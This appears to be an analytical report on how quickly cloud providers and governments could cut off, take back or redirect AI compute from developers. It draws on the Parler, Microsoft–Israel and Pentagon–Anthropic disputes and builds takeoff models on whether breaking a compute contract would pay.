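Microsoft took much longer to act in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, the company's president told employees that it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to one unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

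The services Microsoft disabled for an Israeli defence unit included cloud storage and AI. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). A campaigner quoted in TechYes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests* said that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained. His group wanted Microsoft to end the whole contract, so he had reason to stress what was left, but Microsoft president Brad Smith also described the cutoff as applying to a single unit.

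An extract from the Guardian's reporting, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a huge archive of calls in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. The unit seems to have moved the archive out of the country within days of the August article, before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS instead. There was no public court fight over Microsoft's decision.

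The Guardian put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Moving it all in five days would take an average of about 150 gigabits per second, a high rate but within reach of a large cloud customer. The files of a finished AI model are thousands of times smaller, so a developer with a few days' warning could probably save its models and much of its data. It would still need somewhere to run the models. The Israeli unit mainly needed storage, which is much easier to replace than hundreds of thousands of linked AI chips.

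### The order against Anthropic's business partners

In a dispute with the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wrote that, effective immediately, no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The posts appear in full in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

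Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and they and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Renting chips to Anthropic, investing in it and selling access to Claude are all commercial activity. Read literally, the order would have forced each company to cut Anthropic off at once or risk losing its military work. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Google supplied nearly all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, so obeying the order could have left Anthropic with almost none.

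The formal designation was much narrower. On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter that barred it from supplying certain national-security systems, under a 2010 law that does not authorize a general boycott. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the designation covered only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts (Fortune, 2026). But Hegseth did not withdraw his post, and the department also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

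There is no sign that any cloud company reduced Anthropic's compute. On 5 March, Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the department and keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects (KQ2, citing CNN). Google made a similar statement the next day, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Spiegelstuff (2026) reported that Amazon kept Claude available for non-defense work and helped its defense customers move to alternatives that also ran on AWS.

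These statements were mainly about selling Claude to customers. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* lists the products involved, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Microsoft's and Google's wording about non-defense projects is broad enough to include renting chips to Anthropic, though neither company mentioned doing so.

The later contracts are better evidence on compute. The periods for Anthropic's current minimum payments to Google and Amazon began in April and May 2026, and SpaceX, a large military contractor, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. But a court had blocked Hegseth's order by then, so it is unclear what the suppliers would have done if the order had stayed in force and the department had started punishing companies for ignoring it.

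### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth's post. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

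Lin still took the ban seriously as a threat. At the hearing in March, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it and told her that the department "will take action as needed". She noted that the department could enforce the ban "by quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. An injunction offers little protection against this, since a cloud company that lost a bid would struggle to prove why.

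The other case, about the FASCSA designation, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, on the majority's reading, a supplier with no hostile intent can be a risk because it restricts what its product will do.

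Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argues that the court will likely agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has overturned several rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had been reported by early December.

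The California injunction is now permanent, and the FASCSA designation is still in force. The department can keep contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had told the court that contractors could use Claude for other work under the California designation.

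Neither position would stop a cloud company from renting chips to Anthropic. The designation could still cost Anthropic revenue it needs to pay for compute. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude in government work face legal risk unless Anthropic wins.

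### Standard terms and negotiated contracts

AWS could cut Parler off so quickly because Parler had bought service on the same terms as any other customer. Google Cloud's standard terms are slightly gentler on this point, since they normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy before Google may suspend service. A very large customer can negotiate its own contract. Of the contracts for leading developers' compute, CoreWeave's with OpenAI is the easiest to compare:

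| Situation | AWS's standard terms at the time of the Parler case | CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The customer breaks the acceptable-use policy | AWS may suspend service immediately, on notice | CoreWeave may only make OpenAI cover the costs of third-party claims |
| The customer doesn't pay | AWS may suspend service immediately, on notice | CoreWeave may suspend service after an undisclosed deadline |
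| The supplier wants to leave without a breach | AWS may end the agreement on 30 days' notice | CoreWeave has no general right to leave |
| The government wants the service to stop | AWS may end the agreement to comply with the law or a government request | CoreWeave may suspend service for as long as a binding demand requires |

The difference in the last row would have mattered in the Anthropic dispute. Under AWS's standard wording, a supplier that wanted to stop serving Anthropic could have cited Hegseth's post as a government request. Under CoreWeave's wording, it would have needed a binding demand from an authority with power over the supplier, and the government later conceded that the post had no basis in statute. Anthropic's contracts with the three clouds are unpublished, so it is unclear which version they more closely resemble.

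The protections that customers usually negotiate may also have exceptions. If Musk has the right he claims to take back SpaceX's compute when Anthropic's AI harms humanity, a contract worth billions of dollars a month contains something like the acceptable-use clause AWS relied on.

### What an injunction could do for a developer

A court can order a supplier to keep serving a customer only if the customer has a legal right to the service. If SpaceX gave Anthropic valid notice of termination after the initial periods ended, there would normally be no breach for a court to prevent. Such orders matter more for contracts without an easy exit, such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI, where taking chips back early would be a breach.

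A leading developer could argue irreparable harm more convincingly than Parler did. Courts usually leave a customer to claim damages if money could make up for the loss, as it often can for a website that can find another host. A developer is unlikely to find another supplier with several hundred thousand linked AI chips available at short notice. It could argue that it would lose its position in the industry before trial and that damages could not restore it.

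The public interest is harder to predict. A sudden cutoff would hurt businesses and public services that rely on the developer's models, which favors keeping the service running. But a supplier might claim that the developer's AI was dangerous, and a judge could give that claim the kind of weight that Rothstein gave to violent posts. The Washington court's refusal to suspend Anthropic's designation suggests that some judges would be reluctant to interfere if the government supported the supplier on national-security grounds.

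Courts also rule more slowly than a cloud company can cut off access. Parler waited 10 days to be refused an injunction, and Anthropic waited 17 days to be granted one. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order faster, sometimes within a day, but the judge in Parler's case declined to issue one. A developer whose supplier had already disconnected its chips could lose two or three weeks of research even if it won in court.

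With 30 days' notice, a developer could ask a court to prevent a cutoff, which is usually easier than persuading one to order that service resume. Parler had about a day's notice, over a weekend, and was offline before it sued.

### Large tenants and small ones

Parler's case is weak evidence of whether a cloud company would cut off a tenant that pays billions of dollars a year, because AWS could lose Parler's payments with little effect on its business. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would put at risk both the minimum payments and the value of its shares in the company. It would also have to explain to its other large customers why their contracts were safe.

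Microsoft's decision is weak evidence for a similar reason. It stopped providing one set of services to one unit but kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military, and it acted under pressure from employees and the press. A supplier might want to take a similarly limited step against an AI developer, such as refusing to host a particular model while still providing the developer's research clusters. That would affect the developer's revenue more than its progress in a takeoff.

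The Anthropic case is closest to the situation that matters for takeoff models, because the tenant was a leading developer and the suppliers were its main cloud providers. The suppliers had strong reasons to look for a narrow reading of the order, and their lawyers found one within a week. But they never had to refuse a lawful, specific command, and the $9 billion cloud contract was small compared with what Anthropic was about to promise them. A supplier that depended more on military work might have been less willing to take the risk.

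The cases are more informative about the speed of the technical steps. AWS disconnected a service with millions of users within about a day of giving notice, and the notice period probably took up most of that time. When Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the federal personnel office blocked access the same day. Software that controls accounts and network connections can shut out a large customer in much the same way as a small one, so the number of chips shouldn't slow a cutoff much.

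Replacing a service takes longer. The defense department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, even though they could buy models from other companies. Parler needed five weeks to restore an ordinary website. A developer that lost a large cluster would have to find equivalent chips before it could start moving its work.

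## How quickly compute could be pooled, withdrawn or redirected in a software takeoff

AWS took about a day to cut off Parler, and Microsoft took 50 days to act against the Israeli military unit. Both were quick compared with the multi-year contracts that supply OpenAI and Anthropic, but less so compared with a software takeoff, which some forecasters think could be over in months.

### How long a takeoff might last

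Forecasters time a software takeoff from different starting points. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson starts from the point when AI has automated AI research. He thinks AI could then go from human-level to superintelligent in "a few months or years", and that there's a good chance compute shortages won't slow it until late in the process.

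The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from an earlier point, when an AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year and a 60% chance that it follows within three. The remaining 40% covers slower takeoffs, including simulations in which progress stalls until the developer gets more hardware. With his inputs, the model gives 26% and 43%. He raised both figures partly because a developer with vast amounts of automated labor could switch to research that needs less compute.

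Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from full automation of AI research. Their result depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is roughly the number of times the automated workforce's output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, and earlier estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

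Others are less sure that a takeoff would sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that it would do so only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. It requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do more research per chip, because dividing the same chips among more tasks would leave less compute for each.

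Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, and leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models. People who expect a compute shortage worry mainly about experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software takeoff isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the labs knows whether experiments must grow in this way.

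If compute is the main constraint, a takeoff will be slower and a developer that acquires more chips will gain more from them. If it isn't, a takeoff could be too fast to move chips, but moving them would also matter less. Redirecting compute is therefore most important in takeoffs of roughly six months to a few years, when compute is scarce enough to matter and there is time to move it.

### What extra chips are worth partway through

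Tadepalli's equation for AI progress makes it possible to work out what a change in compute does to a takeoff:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves. $R$ is research output, $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ reflects ideas getting harder to find. If AI does all the research, $R$ equals the number of chips, $Z$, times the research that each chip does, $cA^{\eta}$. Tadepalli holds $Z$ fixed. Letting it change over time gives

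$$\int_{A_0}^{A_1} \frac{dA}{A^{1-\beta+\lambda\eta}} = \delta c^{\lambda} \int_0^{T} Z(t)^{\lambda}\, dt$$

The left side depends only on the developer's starting point, $A_0$, and its target, $A_1$. Reaching the target therefore takes a fixed amount of chip-time, whether the chips arrive early or late. Chips do much more research with better software, but early chips bring that software forward, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

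If $\lambda$ is 1, a developer that gets 50% more chips needs a third less time to reach its target. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it needs only 18% less time. A takeoff modeler can therefore compare developers by their average compute over the takeoff, although this is exact only when $\lambda$ is 1. Assuming that humans contribute nothing and that experiments never run short is also a simplification.

### The steps in redirecting a cluster

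To redirect chips, a company needs the legal right to do so. At Google or Meta, management can decide to redirect chips that serve the company's own products. A company that rents out chips has to wait for the contract or notice period to end, persuade the customer to give them up, or break the contract.

The next step is to clear the work already running. Training software regularly saves its progress, so engineers can stop a run and lose only the work since the last save. Live services take longer because the company has to move users elsewhere or turn off features. A careful company might spend days or weeks on this, while a compute provider that didn't care about its client's customers could cut them off in minutes.

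The time needed to move the new user's models and data onto the cluster depends mostly on network speed. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits per second could copy in under three minutes. Ten petabytes of training data and research records would take about nine days on the same link. Securing an unfamiliar site could take longer than copying, because a developer's best model is the one a thief would most want to steal.

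The time needed to adapt software depends on whether a developer has used that type of chip before. Google has used TPUs for years, so DeepMind would have little to rewrite if it took over TPUs from another part of the company. A lab that had only ever used Nvidia chips could need weeks or months to get good performance from TPUs or Trainium, and Anthropic says that supporting several chip types took it years. Adapting software could take less time in a takeoff, because moving code from one chip to another is well-defined work that is easy to test, and Lifland measures the takeoff from the point when AI can do all of a developer's coding.

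If a whole cluster changes hands, networking takes almost no time because the cables stay in place. Joining it to other clusters is much harder, as SpaceX found with Colossus 1. Moving the racks would mean reinstalling them, which could add weeks or months.

Colossus 1 is also the best real example of a whole cluster changing hands. Anthropic expected to take it over within a month of announcing the deal, though that month excludes any earlier negotiations and preparation. Conditions were favorable because SpaceX wanted to rent out the site, and Anthropic already used Nvidia chips and planned to serve customers there rather than train a large model. Still, the deal suggests that a willing owner can hand over a very large cluster to a competitor in weeks.

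Some of the steps can overlap. If the notice period lasts $N$ days, preparation that doesn't need the chips takes $P$ days, and the final changeover takes $C$ days, the whole process takes

$$\max(N, P) + C$$

A landlord that gives its tenant 90 days' notice can adapt its own software and copy its own data while the tenant is still using the chips. If the changeover then takes a week, the landlord will be using the chips itself 97 days after giving notice.

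### Training, experiments and automated researchers

Pooled chips are rarely all in one place, which hampers some kinds of work more than others. Automated researchers are the easiest to spread across sites, because running them is a form of inference. Tadepalli's model is about this kind of compute, so its predictions apply best to pooled chips.

Small experiments can run almost anywhere, but an experiment meant to show whether an idea works at the scale of the newest models may need thousands of linked chips. A developer might run out of compute for experiments before it runs out of compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. These AI researchers' experiments would all compete for the same clusters.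 For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as separate inputs. If these can't easily substitute for one another, a developer that gains only scattered chips might get much less out of them than its new total suggests.

Large training runs are the hardest case. They need one tightly linked cluster and can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a company leasing out its chips gave notice on the first day of a takeoff, got them back after 90 days and then trained for another 90, its new model would be ready after about six months. Developers can shorten this by training an existing model further or by finding methods that need less compute, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

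A tenant that loses a cluster during a training run can continue from its last saved progress if it has another cluster to use. Suppose a run needs 90 days on 100,000 chips, and the tenant has to move it after 60 days to a cluster half the size. The last 30 days of work would then take about 60 days, or longer if the new cluster has a slower network.

### Google and a tenant with a 90-day lease

Google could pool compute faster than any other company because it already owns so much. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 have Google using 1.71 million H100e internally. If DeepMind took all of these and kept the roughly 600,000 that ran Gemini for Cloud customers, its compute would rise from 1.58 million to about 2.3 million.

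| DeepMind's compute | H100e | Compared with the end of 2025 | What Google would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimated share at the end of 2025 | 1.58M | 1.0 times | Nothing |
| All internal capacity, plus Gemini on Cloud | 2.31M | 1.5 times | AI for advertising, maps and its other products |
| All running chips | 3.42M | 2.2 times | The above, plus all rentals to Cloud customers |
| All chips Google owned, once installed | 4.98M | 3.2 times | The above, plus any of the new chips promised to others |

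The second row is the most that Google could do without breaking a contract or waiting for new chips. Advertising pays for most of what Google does, so managers would be unlikely to take away all of its chips. Taking half of the internal chips that DeepMind doesn't already have would raise DeepMind's compute by only 23%. DeepMind's current share of the internal chips is also uncertain, so the amount left to take could be anywhere from 0.3 million to 1 million H100e.

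For comparison, imagine a tenant with the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, plus the 480,000 that it rented from SpaceX under the June 2026 terms. This mixes two dates, but it gives the tenant 1.67 million H100e, close to DeepMind's starting point. Suppose the landlord could give 90 days' notice at any time, and does so on the first day of the takeoff. Google decides to pool its chips on the same day. Moving the internal chips takes it two weeks, and taking back the Cloud chips, if it breaks its contracts, takes two months. Both of Google's times are guesses. Here is the average compute that each lab would have over the whole takeoff:

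| Length of takeoff | DeepMind, if Google keeps its Cloud contracts | DeepMind, if Google breaks them | Tenant that loses its 90-day lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.19M | 2.56M | 1.67M |
| 6 months | 2.25M | 2.99M | 1.43M |
| 12 months | 2.28M | 3.20M | 1.31M |

In a three-month takeoff, the tenant loses no compute. Over a year, it has 22% less than it would have had with the lease, and DeepMind has 1.7 times as much as the tenant even if Google honors every contract. More of that gap comes from Google's internal chips than from the lost lease, because DeepMind would still have had about 1.4 times as much if the tenant had kept its lease.

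The tenant could protect its research by giving up customers. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use. If the tenant divided its chips the same way, it would have about 1.1 million H100e for this work before losing the lease. Moving all of its remaining 1.19 million H100e to this work would give it slightly more than before, but it would have nothing left to serve paying customers and might not be able to free every chip. A developer that loses a lease could therefore lose revenue before it loses research compute.

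### New chips during a takeoff

The comparison above leaves out new chips, which is reasonable for three months but not for a year. Developers couldn't order much more capacity after a takeoff had begun. According to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, data centers of more than a gigawatt typically take years to build, and Meta's Hyperion is expected to take four to five. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years.

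But companies would keep installing the chips already on the way. At the end of 2025, installing every chip already sold would have raised the world's running compute by about 25%, if installation lagged sales by one quarter. If the world's total compute grows 2.6 times in a year, as it recently has, about 60% of the compute at the end of the year will come from chips that nobody had at the start.

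New chips are the easiest to give to a favored lab, though contracts already promise many of them to particular customers. A provider could still deliver those late and blame construction, which is much harder to challenge than disconnecting a running cluster. Over a year-long takeoff, such delays could leave a developer behind even if it kept every chip it already had.

### Would a landlord break its contract?

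The largest contracts run for years, longer than most of the takeoffs in which compute would be decisive, so a provider that wanted those chips back would have to break its contract. The customer could usually claim the cost of replacing the compute, minus what it would have paid under the contract. Google's outside customers rented about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Suppose Google took all of it back for six months, and those customers had been paying $1.34 per H100e-hour and had to pay $3.55 elsewhere. That is the highest price Anthropic could have been paying SpaceX in June 2026. The customers' damages would be about $11 billion, and Google would also lose about $6.5 billion in rent. The total is a little more than Alphabet spent in 2025 on shared AI research and its other "Alphabet-level activities".

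Paying $11 billion looks affordable for a company that thinks it is about to pull decisively ahead, and some contracts would reduce the bill by capping damages. But the estimate holds only if the customers could find replacements, and there may not be a million spare H100e anywhere. Customers might also claim lost profits, if their contracts allow it. The damage to the rest of Google's business could be larger still, because its other cloud customers might leave and its stake in Anthropic would lose value.

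The landlord would pay all of this even if the takeoff never came. If $p$ is the chance that the takeoff is real and the chips decide who wins it, $G$ is what winning is worth and $B$ is the total cost of breaking the contracts, a landlord that cared only about money would do it when

$$pG > B$$

If a breach cost $50 billion and the landlord had a 10% chance of winning, winning would have to be worth more than $500 billion to justify the breach. That is a lot, but Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone was worth $386 billion in early December 2026. The cost could deter a landlord that vaguely suspected a takeoff, but probably not one that was nearly sure.

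Courts might not act in time to change this. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a developer cut off from compute for the 17 days that Anthropic waited for its injunction would miss progress that would take nearly six months at today's pace. An emergency order would come faster, but the judge would first have to accept that the developer needed to keep its chips because an intelligence explosion was under way.

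### What the landlord knows

A cloud company can only take advantage of a takeoff if it knows or suspects that one has begun. Chan and colleagues warn that a developer could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing, because developers use their newest systems internally first. If traffic from the developer's customers fell, the cloud company might guess that the developer had moved compute to research, but the developer could also be preparing an ordinary training run.

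Google, Microsoft and Amazon could also learn from their own labs. If AI were doing most of the work there, they might guess that a leading tenant was at the same stage. SpaceX could do the same with SpaceXAI. CoreWeave and Oracle have no comparable lab, so they would have to rely on outside signs, such as tenants offering much higher prices for extra chips.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to report, to them and to outside auditors, how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving. If regulators published the figures, companies that rent chips to developers and have a right to end their contracts might do so sooner. Developers will probably cite this risk to argue for keeping the reports confidential. That argument deserves some suspicion, because they have other reasons to want confidentiality.

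A landlord that doesn't know how much progress its tenant is making might still take back its chips, either because it wrongly believes the tenant is about to pull ahead or because compute has become expensive. Musk gave expensive compute as one reason he might end Anthropic's rental, and he could act on it without knowing anything about Claude's progress.

### What tenants can do beforehand

A developer will usually know about its own progress before the companies that rent it chips do. If it expects research to speed up within a year, it could replace 90-day rentals with firm two-year contracts while those are still available at ordinary prices. A wrong guess would leave it paying for two years of chips it doesn't need.

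A developer can also match the work to the contract. A three-month training run is safest on chips that nobody can recall, while clusters that can be withdrawn at short notice suit inference and small experiments, which the developer can restart elsewhere. If SpaceX took back Colossus 1, for example, Anthropic would have to limit its service or move customers onto other chips, but it wouldn't lose a half-finished model.

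Keeping copies of models and data with a second supplier costs little, and testing the software there costs little compared with losing weeks after a cutoff. Neither step would replace the lost chips. A developer could rent extra capacity in advance, but an additional million H100e for six months would cost about $15.5 billion at $3.55 per H100e-hour. That is a little under a third of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, so OpenAI could perhaps afford it.

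Finding the chips would be harder. At the end of 2025, most of the world's running compute was outside the five leading labs, doing work such as running recommender systems or other companies' models. A developer in a hurry could pay the users of this compute to give up their capacity. This would be the most peaceful kind of pooling, but the owner would have to agree as well as the user, because contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI don't let the customer resell capacity without permission. Buying a whole company might work better, since its contracts can come with it.

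There may also be less compute to buy if the takeoff comes later. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. By then, a leader could no longer gain much from idle or low-value chips and would have to take compute from its closest competitor.

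### Pooling by government order

A government could pool compute by order and skip most of the bargaining. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers an order that would multiply OpenBrain's compute by 2.5. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, giving OpenAI all the compute of the other four labs would have multiplied its compute by 3.5, from 1.74 million to 6.13 million H100e.

OpenAI couldn't have used it all immediately. About three-quarters of Google's compute is in TPUs. If DeepMind's share has the same mix, TPUs and Anthropic's Trainium chips would have made up about 40% of what OpenAI gained, and OpenAI wrote its research software mainly for Nvidia chips. The clusters would still have been separate, so the order would have helped more with running automated researchers than with one giant training run. OpenAI would also have needed cooperation from staff at the labs that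 had just lost their compute, or at least from the cloud companies that ran it.

The Defense Production Act gives the president part of the power needed to redirect compute. He can require companies to accept certain orders and fill them first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities that he considers necessary for national defense. Under Commerce Department rules, a contractor with a priority order can pass that priority on to its suppliers. The Pentagon could give OpenBrain such an order, and OpenBrain could use it to move ahead of other customers at Amazon or Microsoft. Suppliers normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, so the legal step could take less than a month.

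The act also protects companies from damages when obeying an order makes them break a contract. A tenant that lost its chips this way couldn't recover its losses from the cloud company, though it might sue the government. An order would therefore make it much cheaper for a cloud company to drop a tenant it already wanted to drop.

The law doesn't let the president take the chips and give them to someone else. Owners would keep title and receive payment. The act's original power to requisition property expired in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. To use the act to control the distribution of a scarce material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is essential to national defense and that defense needs can't be met otherwise without significant disruption. Most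 of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

A company could argue in court that helping one AI developer beat its competitors isn't national defense. It isn't clear how a court would rule. Judges often defer to the president on security, as the Washington appeals court did over Anthropic's designation, but the California court blocked Hegseth's broader order within 27 days. If OpenBrain got the chips before a ruling, it might already have gained most of the benefit by the time a challenge succeeded.

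In late February 2026, the newsletter ExoBrain (2026) reported that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless the company allowed unrestricted military use of Claude. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. It had wanted access to a model, which is a much smaller demand than making a developer hand its chips to a competitor.

A government could also help a favored developer by slowing down the others, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers to limit automated AI research could allow this. A regulator with such powers could order cloud companies to pause research by every lab except one. The favored lab would gain no chips, but the order could take effect as soon as the cloud companies switched off access, because nobody would have to move data, adapt software or connect clusters.
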